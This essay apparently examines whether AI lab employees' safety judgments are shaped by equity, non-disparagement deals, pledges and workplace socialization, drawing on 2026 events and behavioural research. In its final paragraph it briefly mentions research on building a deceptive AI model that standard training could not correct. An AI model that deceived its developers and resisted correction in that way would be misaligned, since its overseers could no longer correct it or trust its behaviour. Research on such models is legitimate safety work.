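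The signatories asked for less than some headlines suggested. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, as saying that many of those he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one later. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that some of them had doubts even about that. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

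*Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter in statements to CNN. An employee at either company who signed it was therefore agreeing with her employer, so her signature is weak evidence of independence. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories signed anonymously, and at least some of them presumably thought signing openly was risky.

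The resignation of Coxon, a 27-year-old who had signed the letter, drew far more attention on 8 September. In posts quoted by TheWrap (2026), he wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers sound measured in the press but admit their fear in private. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first.

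He did not accuse Anthropic of insincerity. He told Mills that he hadn't seen it compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected the pressure to race would force companies to cut corners. He left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested. According to the translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he was also hopeful about an agreement on pace between American labs, which he thought incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made more feasible.

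*‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. An Anthropic spokesperson later said the company had long been open about AI's risks and benefits and was building its models with strong safeguards, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*.

Two of Anthropic's own safety researchers had already answered in public. Hubinger wrote, in a post quoted by TheWrap, that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought the company was doing what it could but did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligent system reliably do what people intend. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that developers carry on because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing against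 less responsible rivals. He said many staff "desperately want to slow down".

People inside the companies were less surprised than the public. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "Jacob took the group chat public," according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. Researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed his posts in office channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Six employees told The New York Times that some workers were urging top executives to pause development until better safeguards existed.

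Others spoke under their own names. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold their companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged people staying in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage.

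The companies' leaders also changed their positions, at least in what they said. Altman told OpenAI staff that the company would slow down if rival labs did too. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models. Two people with knowledge of the matter told the New York Times that the companies feared an agreement among themselves to slow down could bring antitrust trouble. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public.

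### What the episode rules out

After September, it is hard to argue that working at a lab generally makes people stop believing in the danger. Hubinger and Marks could have played it down but didn't, and the messages between colleagues suggest that many others agreed with Coxon before he spoke publicly. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, thinks people had kept quiet because they feared looking alarmist. If he is right, some of the earlier calm was insincere. However, Marks's claim about senior staff is only his impression, and the people who spoke up may differ from the thousands who didn't.

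The episode is much weaker evidence about conduct. Of the people who spoke out while employed at a lab, only Coxon is known to have quit over his beliefs. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two weeks after he resigned. Hubinger might be right to stay, since a safety researcher who leaves can't make the next model safer. Marks said he stayed because he hoped his work would reduce the risk. But someone who had been captured only in conduct would also keep working, sincerely afraid, and could give similar reasons. The EA Forum critique of Anthropic accepts that the staff care about safety but questions what the company would do when it matters most.

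Some of the staff's conduct counts against capture. Asking executives to pause development, or organising to enforce safety commitments, could badly hurt an employer's business if it succeeded. It isn't clear what these efforts achieved. Amodei announced his six-week training delay at the end of November, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a new model for more than a month to protect it better against theft. Outsiders can't check the original schedule or when training starts, and the company kept releasing its existing products.

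If the delay is real, it complicates the argument from competition. Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. These decisions, and the months Anthropic spent holding back Mythos, suggest that a leading lab can slow down a little without waiting for its rivals. Competition may rule out a year's pause but still allow a six-week delay. People inside the lab decide whether to take such a delay, and capture could still affect their judgment.

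### Outsiders have incentives too

Outsiders have audiences, donors and friends who can influence their views, so those views are not a neutral standard for judging whether insiders have drifted. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei complained that some of the "least sensible voices" on AI risk rose to prominence in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts, and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He has an obvious interest in saying so. Still, campaigners may lose followers and disappoint colleagues if they conclude that a particular launch was reasonable, and employees may face similar pressure if they conclude that it was reckless.

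Some outsiders are biased in the opposite direction. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to win regulation that would suit the company. Sacks was outside the labs but not neutral, because he was defending an administration that wanted AI companies to move quickly. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei weren't faking their concern. Even the commentator Liron Shapira, who calls Anthropic's mission hypocritical, agreed that its employees are genuinely worried.

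If a survey found that lab staff put the risk of catastrophe at 15 per cent and outside campaigners put it at 40, researchers would still have to find out which group had changed its estimate, and why.

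## Whether a financial stake changes what people believe

Money is easier to measure than friendship or belonging, and Anthropic had to publish a lot of financial information in October 2026, when it filed to list on the Nasdaq stock exchange. Its shares began trading there on 19 November at an offer price of $83. The filing shows roughly what staff would lose by leaving or by harming the company's prospects. It can't show whether such sums change what people sincerely think, and the best evidence on that comes from experiments and other industries.

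### What the staff hold

A stock option lets an employee buy a share later at an exercise price, which the company sets when it grants the option. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), Anthropic's outstanding options had an average exercise price of $2.89 and carried a paper gain of $98.2 billion on 30 June, including $50.1 billion on vested options. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* put the gain three months later at $119 billion, including about $73 billion on vested options. Options granted up to the end of 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents.

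Suppose a safety researcher has 100,000 options at the average exercise price of $2.89. At $83 a share, she gains $80.11 on each option, or about $8 million in total before tax. If the options vest evenly over four years and she resigns after two, she gives up about $4 million. Each extra month she stays is worth roughly $167,000.

Her options also give her a financial interest in particular decisions. If delaying a model cut the share price by 5 per cent, her 100,000 options, vested and unvested, would lose $415,000 in value. She would keep her vested options if she resigned, so a former employee who defends the company may still have a large financial stake in it.

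Recent recruits have less to gain. With an exercise price of $25.91, the price investors paid for staff shares in April 2026, the same 100,000 options would yield $5.7 million.

The widely repeated claim that nearly everyone at Anthropic is a millionaire comes from Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies. Its model puts about 5,100 employees above $1 million and about 600 above $100 million. The research firm Sacra estimated that only 2,800 current and former employees might hold $1 million or more. Sacra counted only vested equity and assumed a somewhat lower value for the company, which may explain much of the difference. The filing doesn't give individual holdings for ordinary staff, so outsiders can't check either model.

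Anthropic staff could sell shares before the listing. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that in 2025 the company offered to buy back up to a fifth of the shares of anyone who had been there two years, with a limit of $2 million per person. In February 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* described plans for a larger sale. In April, selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sold about 180 million shares for $4.66 billion.

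Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading and another 35 per cent after the company's annual results. Restrictions last up to 180 days for most existing holders and up to a year for the founders and the largest shareholders, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Most of the staff's wealth was therefore still tied to the share price on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training a new model. The delay is some evidence that a company can act against its staff's immediate financial interest.

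OpenAI is still private and discloses less. In October 2025, its current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. The Wall Street Journal later put its average stock pay for that year at about $1.5 million per employee. OpenAI may list as early as 2027 and has reportedly sought a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

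Google DeepMind's staff receive shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, and can sell them on the open market after they vest. Alphabet does not publish how much stock these staff hold. It earns most of its money from advertising, so a delayed AI model should affect its share price less than a similar delay would affect Anthropic's. If equity biases safety staff, the bias should therefore be weaker at DeepMind than at Anthropic, but nobody seems to have tested this.

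Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, said that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they might give up by leaving, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. Equity is meant to keep people in their jobs and seems to do so, whether or not it changes what they believe.

### Experiments on money and belief

In the 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same file from a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and they bargained over a settlement for real money, with delay costing them both. Before bargaining, each privately guessed what a judge would award and was offered a bonus for guessing close to the true figure. The plaintiffs' guesses still averaged about $14,500 higher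 than the defendants'.

The researchers then let some students read the file before telling them which side they would be on. The gap between the two sides' guesses fell from about $18,600 to $6,900. Of these pairs, 6 per cent failed to settle, compared with 28 per cent of the pairs who knew their roles from the start. Much of the bias apparently arose while people were reading the file already knowing their side.

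A safety researcher reads most of her evidence about her employer's models after the company has promised her shares, much like the students who knew their roles. Unlike the students, who spent a short session on a case they would never see again, she works on the same questions for years and may see her predictions fail, which ought to correct some of the bias. This correction will be weakest for the risks that matter most, because she gets no feedback from a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

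Auditors are a closer comparison. They check a company's accounts for the benefit of investors, but the company pays them. In a 2010 paper, *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman asked people to value a fictional firm that was up for sale. Some played the seller's auditor and others the buyer's. When the participants later gave private estimates, with a reward for matching those of impartial experts, their estimates still favoured their own client. The researchers concluded that the participants believed their biased figures.

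Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore had described early results in a 2002 article, *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*. The sellers' auditors privately valued the firm about 30 per cent higher than the buyers' auditors did. The article also reports a study in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous sets of accounts. Those who imagined that the company itself had hired them were on average 30 per cent more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules.

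These professionals had no shares in the imaginary company, and their decisions could not affect their real pay, but imagining a relationship with the company was enough to shift their judgments. This makes the result more relevant to lab staff, who also judge ambiguous evidence about an organization they belong to. It also suggests that removing equity may not eliminate the bias, since a researcher on a flat salary would still work for the lab.

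In *Valuing Peace* (2019), Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo tested whether owning financial assets changes how people vote. Before Israel's 2015 election, they recruited about 1,300 likely voters, gave most of them, chosen at random, Israeli or Palestinian financial assets worth roughly $50 to $100, and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. Because the choice was random, those who received assets and those who did not should have started with similar politics. Those who received them became about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to vote for parties that favoured the peace process than those who did not.

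Nobody could expect a single vote to raise the value of a $100 portfolio, so simple self-interest doesn't explain the change. The participants became more aware of the economic risks of conflict, probably because they now had a reason to follow the financial news. This looks more like learning than motivated reasoning, though their holdings influenced what they learned. An engineer who owns shares in a lab might similarly come to read more about revenue and rivals than about accidents. The effect should be weaker for a safety researcher, whose job is to study what could go wrong.

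The stakes were much larger in a poor settlement outside Buenos Aires, where about 1,800 families had occupied land in 1981. The government later tried to buy the land and give the families legal title. Some of the original owners accepted compensation while others fought in court for years, so luck largely determined which families got titles. Rafael Di Tella, Sebastian Galiani and Ernesto Schargrodsky surveyed the families about two decades later. In *The Formation of Beliefs* (2007), they reported that families with titles scored 20 per cent higher than families without them on an index of pro-market beliefs, such as the belief that a person can succeed without the support of a large group.

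This is the best evidence that a life-changing asset can alter someone's outlook for years. However, a land title brings security as well as wealth, and the survey asked about general attitudes. New millionaires at a lab seem more likely to become friendlier to private enterprise than to misread a test for dangerous abilities. Still, a safety researcher who trusts markets more may also become more willing to trust companies to regulate themselves.

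*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong, 2014) examined the private home purchases of 400 managers who worked in securitization, the business of bundling mortgages into investments. If they had known that house prices were about to collapse, they should have sold their own homes or put off buying. On average they did neither, and some bought more property near the top of the market. They seem to have believed in the dangerous product they were selling.

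But the study doesn't show that their pay caused the belief. The researchers also followed lawyers and stock analysts who didn't work in housing, and they didn't see the crash coming either. The managers' bonuses may have biased them, or they may have made the same mistake as almost everybody else.

This test would be hard to repeat at an AI lab. An employee who expected house prices to crash could profit by selling her house, but one who expects AI to kill everyone gains little by selling her shares. Writing about investors, thezvi similarly notes that Anthropic's stock and bonds would perform identically in that case. Keeping the shares is therefore poor evidence that someone thinks the company is safe.

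None of these studies involved people who had joined a company to make it less dangerous, and none involved fortunes as large as those of Anthropic's staff. Great wealth might weaken the effect, because a researcher with $20 million in vested shares has less use for another million and can afford to quit more easily than a newcomer with a mortgage and nothing vested. Some newcomers leave anyway, as Coxon did before any of his Anthropic shares had vested. The experiments make some bias likely among lab staff, but they give no good way to estimate its size.

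### Paying for silence

A company can also use equity to control what people say. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it and never to reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had left that April because he no longer trusted the company to handle very powerful AI responsibly. He refused to sign, and said the equity he expected to lose was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

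Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel vested equity. Within days OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from those terms, except where the company had made the same promise in return, and told them it would not cancel their vested equity.

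Habryka soon made a similar accusation against Anthropic on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. He wrote in *Habryka's Shortform Feed* that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to say anything bad about the company, and to keep the promise secret. He wasn't aware of Anthropic withholding vested equity.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in the thread that the company had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity. He wrote that it had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States, but had come to see that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing them since 1 June. He said that former staff were now free to say they had signed, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone raising safety concerns.

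McCandlish also wrote that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A former employee replied that his agreement had explicitly forbidden this, and that Anthropic had since released him from it. One person who signed a secret agreement when leaving in mid-2022 didn't think the company had behaved that badly, and another who left in June 2023 had never been offered one. A startup founder in the thread pointed out that lawyers' standard severance letters usually contain both clauses.

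OpenAI's terms threatened money that people had already earned, while Anthropic's seem to have offered extra money in return for a signature. Neither agreement could change the signer's own opinion of the company, but both could affect the opinions of colleagues and outsiders, who heard less criticism than they otherwise would have. The silence of former staff before mid-2024 was therefore bad evidence that they were content.

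### Pledging the shares to charity

Many people at Anthropic plan to give much of their money away. The seven founders have each pledged 80 per cent of their equity to philanthropy, although the filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the pledges at $112 billion at the offer price. If the founders fulfil them, each will still have about $4 billion.

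About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a scheme in which the company matches gifts of shares, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* gives the terms. People hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged. Later recruits can pledge up to a quarter, and the company adds one share for each one pledged.

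A pledge reduces what an employee personally gains from a higher share price, which should reduce any bias that comes from wanting to be rich. But the matching gives her another reason to want the price to rise. Suppose an early employee owns 100,000 vested shares. Without a pledge, each $1 rise in the share price is worth $100,000 to her. If she pledges half with a three-to-one match, the same rise is worth $50,000 to her and $200,000 to the charities she has chosen. If she cares about those charities as much as about herself, her interest in the share price is two and a half times as large.

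Zarkesh worries that altruism makes compromises on safety easier to justify, and that worry applies to these gifts too. An employee might distrust her judgment if she noticed that a quick launch would buy her a bigger house. She is less likely to distrust it if the launch would pay for malaria treatment or AI safety research. This worry is plausible, but no study seems to have compared the safety judgments of people who have pledged their shares with those of colleagues who haven't.

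The interest in the share price ends once the charity sells the shares. But many employees can't give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Anthropic has also tied some of its own giving to the price. It set aside 5 per cent of its shares for a public benefit fund. The fund could receive another 2 per cent each time the company's value passes certain milestones, the next at about $124.50 a share, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The board decides whether to contribute these extra shares.

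Pledging also gives employees votes on certain matters, through a special class of shares they receive almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged. According to thezvi's reading of the filing, the founders and employees can together vote to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses most of Anthropic's directors.

The money also affects organizations that have never worked for a lab. TechCrunch estimated that Anthropic employees may have pledged $23 billion and that the company's match could add $53 billion. Its interviews suggested that much of this would go to AI safety research and groups linked with effective altruism. A safety nonprofit that expects such gifts has a financial interest in Anthropic's success, even if none of its staff own shares.

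Some charities are already preparing. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026, partly because it expected much more money for this kind of work. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a nonprofit for wild animal welfare, has met a couple of Anthropic employees and told the Associated Press that his group tries to be "gentle and slow and respectful" when approaching potential donors. That is sensible fundraising for a group with no reason to criticise Anthropic, but it would be harder for a group whose job is to criticise the company.

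Some effective altruists worry that donors who made their fortunes at Anthropic will prefer technical research, which assumes that somebody will build very powerful AI, to campaigns against building it. That preference could narrow the range of safety work even if nobody asks a nonprofit to keep quiet. But thousands of donors are likely to have more varied priorities than a single corporate sponsor, and some of those most frightened of AI may want to pay for scrutiny of their own employer. No safety group is publicly known to have softened its criticism in the hope of a gift from Anthropic's staff.

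### Changing the terms of pay

If a concentrated stake is the problem, staff could sell their shares and put the money into a broad fund. Anthropic's early buybacks helped staff do this, but its limits on sales after the listing make it harder. The founders have a further reason to keep their shares. They control the company through a jointly owned vehicle, and a founder who sells too many shares can lose their place in it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The rule ensures that the people in control have a stake in the company, which investors usually like, but it also keeps those who decide whether to delay a model exposed to the financial cost of delay.

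A lab could also let people who resign over safety keep some of the shares that would have vested later. They would lose less by resigning in protest, but anyone who was leaving anyway could claim to be protesting, and the company would have to judge whose reasons were real. Shorter vesting periods would also reduce what people lose by leaving, because the next vesting date is never far away, and the company wouldn't have to judge anyone's reasons. Neither change would stop people caring about the value of the shares they already own.

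Another approach is to give important decisions to people with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that companies often pay directors in shares because this "helps to align their incentives with the financial interests of stockholders". The trustees who choose most of Anthropic's directors hold no equity and receive no share of the profits, which Anthropic stressed when it appointed the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke as a trustee. The company evidently accepts that shares can influence judgment. Yet it pays its safety staff partly in shares, and they examine the models far more closely than the trustees do.

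Disclosing a financial conflict of interest is easier than removing it, but may backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20, and when they had to disclose this incentive they suggested about $24. Perhaps they felt freer to exaggerate once people had been warned.

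The most encouraging result comes from Babcock and Loewenstein's lawsuit game. Telling students about the bias did little good, but asking them to list the weaknesses of their own side's case before bargaining cut the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35 per cent to 4 per cent. Before each launch, a lab could similarly have every member of its safety team write down the best argument for delay without first hearing what anyone else thinks. It could also have the team agree, before anyone runs a test, on what result would justify a delay. Both steps would cost very little, and neither requires anyone to give up equity.

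## How new employees take on a company's views

Besides the work itself, someone who joins a frontier lab learns which test results people trust, whose opinion settles an argument, and which worries sound naive. Psychologists call this socialization, the process by which a newcomer learns and adopts an organization's norms and beliefs. Van Maanen and Schein gave the standard account in *Toward a theory of organizational socialization* (1977; final version 1979). They wrote that newcomers learn to see the organization's world "as do their more experienced colleagues" (quoted in Thomas, 1999).

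Most of this is harmless, and nobody could do the job without it. It becomes capture if a safety researcher also absorbs her colleagues' view of how much risk is acceptable, without evidence that the view is right.

### Hiring people who fit

The process begins at the job interview. Rivera (2012), in *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, drew on 120 interviews with people who hired for elite investment banks, law firms and consultancies. The people hiring wanted candidates who were competent but who also resembled them in hobbies, experiences and manner. Cable and Judge (1997), in *Interviewers' Perceptions of Person-Organization Fit and Organizational Selection Decisions*, studied 38 interviewers and 93 applicants and found that interviewers could judge with some accuracy whether an applicant's values matched the organization's.

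Anthropic holds "culture interviews" in which it asks candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, according to the Free Press Journal, which relays reporting by Axios and Fortune. In an unverified anonymous post on Blind, a forum for employees, one candidate wrote that they would not be happy with that outcome. Amodei has reportedly worried that large fortunes could make it harder to retain staff committed to the mission.

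The question is a sensible guard against material capture, because someone who would be devastated by the loss may hesitate to recommend a delay. But candidates can guess the right answer and give it even if it isn't true. The question may also favour people who already believe in the company's cause. Money would sway them less than it would someone who sees the work as just a job, but they may be easier to persuade of the company's views.

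### The first months

Van Maanen and Schein described six choices an organization makes, deliberately or not, about its newcomers. It can train them in groups or individually, and apart from other staff or on the job. It can fix the order of the stages they go through or leave it open, and do the same with the timetable. It can give them experienced colleagues as role models or let them work things out alone. It can affirm the identity they arrive with or try to strip it away, as a military boot camp does.

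Ashforth and Saks, in *Socialization tactics*, surveyed business school graduates four months and ten months into new jobs. Graduates whose employers took a more structured approach to bringing in new hires identified more with the organization and were less inclined to quit, but they also made fewer attempts to change how their jobs were done. That may suit a company that wants reliable accountants, but safety staff join a lab partly to change how it does things. The survey relied on self-reports, and structured employers may attract people who like structure.

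Newcomers start adjusting quickly. Thomas describes a study in which Debra Major and colleagues asked 248 graduating students about their expectations before they started work, then followed up four weeks into the job. Unmet expectations generally made people less satisfied and less committed, but the effect tended to be smaller for those who got on well with their boss and team. A researcher who finds her lab less careful than she had hoped may likewise mind less if she likes the people around her.

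Newcomers also pick up the company's language. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had led staff at a holiday party in chanting "Feel the AGI!" AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Staff also made a Slack emoji of the phrase. The chant was presumably fun, but a newcomer who joins in also repeats the idea that AGI is close and that her company will build it.

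Newcomers also learn which labels to avoid. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews lab researchers off the record, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that "doomer" had become a low-status label in Silicon Valley for people who want to slow AI down. She thinks the label puts impressionable young people off careful work. According to Qureshi's summary, technical safety research seems better protected from this stigma, partly because famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about AI's dangers. A safety researcher may therefore be able to keep their status while studying how models deceive people, but find it harder to argue for regulation.

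### Going along, belonging and believing

A newcomer who repeats her colleagues' views may not hold them. In 1958 the social psychologist Herbert Kelman distinguished three kinds of agreement. In compliance, a person agrees in order to gain a reward or avoid a penalty. In identification, she agrees because the view is part of a relationship she values. In internalization, she accepts the view because it fits her own values.

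Kelman tested the distinction in 1954 on students at a Black college, shortly before the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools. The students heard a recording of a speaker arguing for keeping some colleges all-Black. Kelman told some students that the speaker controlled the college's funding, others that he was a student leader, and others that he was an expert historian. The students then gave their opinions, first in answers that the speaker would see, then anonymously, and then anonymously again a week or two later.

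Students who had heard the funder agreed with him mainly when they thought he would see their answers. Those who had heard the student leader also agreed in private, but less when asked later in a different setting. Those who had heard the historian tended to keep agreeing.

If lab staff resemble these students, those who are only complying would reveal their own views in an anonymous survey, while views held through identification should fade some time after a person leaves. Identification is the closest of Kelman's processes to cultural capture, and Kwak's argument about group membership depends on it. Internalization is harder to classify, because a researcher may have internalized the lab's view after a respected colleague showed her good evidence, or she may have accepted thin evidence because she respected him.

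### How much people change

The best-known study of this kind, *Matching People and Organizations* (Chatman, 1991), tracked 171 new auditors, whose job is to check companies, at eight of the largest American accounting firms. To compare each recruit's values with the firm's, Chatman used 54 value statements, on matters such as taking risks and being careful, which people sort from most to least characteristic.

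Newly hired auditors whose values matched their firm's at the start adjusted to it faster. Those who went through the most vigorous socialization later fitted the firm better than the others did, and those who fitted best were more satisfied and stayed longer. The auditors who remained therefore resembled their firms partly because of who was hired, partly because recruits changed, and partly because those who fitted less well left sooner.

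The employees who fit a company worst tend to be the ones who leave, which can easily make it look as if those who stayed have changed their views. To measure change, researchers have to compare the scores of those who stayed with their own scores on arrival, not with the average for everyone the firm hired.

Daniel Cable and Charles Parsons surveyed people before they looked for jobs and again up to 18 months after they graduated from college. Their 2001 paper linked changes in newcomers' values to some of the tactics that Van Maanen and Schein had described: giving newcomers a clear sequence and timetable, and having experienced colleagues guide them and affirm who they were. Training people formally and in groups had no measurable relation to fit.

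Other researchers have found less change. *Changes in person-organization fit* (Cooper Thomas, Van Vianen and Anderson, 2004) measured newcomers when they started and again four months later. Socially supportive tactics made people feel that they fitted in better but did not bring their values any closer to the organization's. Four months may be too short for values to shift, but *Selection-socialization control in auditing firms*, a University of Arizona dissertation, found no evidence that longer service at an audit firm made people's perceived values more alike.

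Some newcomers become less devoted to their employers. Thomas describes research by Sandra Robinson and colleagues, who followed business graduates for two years. On average, the graduates came to believe that their employers owed them more, including higher pay and faster promotion, and that they owed their employers less loyalty.

Hiring evidently accounts for much of the match between people and their employers, and socialization sometimes adds to it. These studies don't show that the two contribute in fixed proportions. They also mostly measure general values, so they could miss a change in a safety researcher who still values caution as much as ever but has changed her mind about whether a particular launch was cautious.

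### Reminding bankers of their jobs

A group's norms might also affect people only when they are thinking of themselves as members. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, tested this on 128 employees of a large international bank. Each employee tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online, knowing which outcomes could earn about $20 per toss. Nobody could tell whether a particular employee had lied, but honest reports should average about 50 per cent wins.

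Before the coin tosses, half the bankers answered questions about their work and half about everyday matters such as how much television they watched. The second group reported winning 51.6 per cent of tosses, close to the 50 per cent expected from honest reporting. The first group reported 58.2 per cent. Similar reminders about work had no such effect on people from other industries. Maréchal told Inverse that questions about banking remind bankers of the industry's norms.

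In 2015 and 2016, Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo ran the same task with 1,282 bankers from five populations (*Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, 2019). They found some dishonesty in the Middle East and Asia-Pacific, but thinking about work did not significantly increase it. In *After 2008 the reputation of bankers took a nosedive* (2019), Rahwan and Fasolo concluded that banking culture varies between institutions and countries.

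The original researchers answered that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less likely to take part. They had a point, since the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* reports that only two of the 27 institutions approached agreed, both commercial banks. But the original result came from one bank, and a gap of under seven points among 128 people may have been partly due to chance. This evidence is too weak to assume that reminding lab staff of their employer distorts their judgment. Even the original effect was a brief change in conduct, which is much less than capture.

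### Working for a cause

At a company whose stated mission is to benefit the world, an employee who criticises the firm can seem to be attacking that mission, and one who resigns can feel that she is abandoning it. This pressure should be strongest on people who joined for the mission, which includes most safety staff.

Anthropic's mission gives new employees a particular reason to want the company to grow. Jared Kaplan told a Vox reporter in 2023 that the difficulty of experimenting on frontier models, which few organizations besides well-funded companies can build, badly held back safety research. By that argument, every useful safety experiment is also a reason for Anthropic to stay at the frontier. The reporter noted that this could seem "more than a little self-serving". Anthropic replied that it was a public benefit corporation, which gives it some legal protection if it puts other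 goals ahead of profit. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said that it might not suit investors who cared only about returns.

When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. They complained that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The board's remark was defensible, because OpenAI's primary duty under its charter is to humanity, but the employees who signed chose the company over that reading of its mission.

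Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, later said that some employees wanted to protect a coming share sale, while others loved their teams or cared about the work. She also said that people were afraid to cross Altman. Bret Taylor, the board's next chair, responded that more than 95 per cent of employees had asked for Altman's return. Employees could have signed that request out of fear, loyalty or conviction, and the percentage doesn't show which.

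Staff can also hold their employer to its mission. In 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly 5 per cent of its staff, signed a letter saying that work for militaries went against the company's mission and its AI principles. Google told Time magazine, which reported the letter, that it followed those principles and that its disputed contract with the Israeli government was not aimed at weapons or intelligence work.

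Mrinank Sharma, who joined Anthropic straight from his doctorate, tried to use the company's values in a similar way. In his resignation letter, published in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he said he was especially proud of his recent work on "internal transparency mechanisms" to help the company live up to those values. He also wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He had explained this in two internal documents but said confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them, so outsiders can't tell what the pressures were or how the company responded.

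Sharma's letter also praises his colleagues' kindness and their willingness to make difficult decisions. Amodei also acknowledged the pressure, saying in an interview that month that Anthropic was under enormous commercial pressure, which its safety work made harder. Sharma's letter is better evidence that the pressures exist than that they change people's minds, because he noticed them and left, while someone whose mind they had changed might not have thought them worth mentioning.

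The researchers Sun interviewed had widely different politics and expectations of AI, which also counts against the idea that labs make their employees all think alike. Some were hopeful, some thought the technology was coming whatever they did, and some wanted to secure their own futures before AI took most jobs. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all said they had no idea. But Sun chose whom to interview, and some of them were her friends. Zarkesh also remembered Anthropic as a place where people came close to all thinking alike.

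Defenders of the labs can also argue that the labs recruit for dissent. Anthropic hired Carlsmith after he spent years writing about how AI might turn on its developers, and it employs Hubinger, who says publicly that AI could well kill everyone. Staff also have ways to object. Anthropic's 2024 RSP promised them a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously. At the meeting Vox attended, Hubinger described an attempt to build a deceptive model that standard training could not fix. Kaplan warned him not to assume he was right, since the training might remove the deception.

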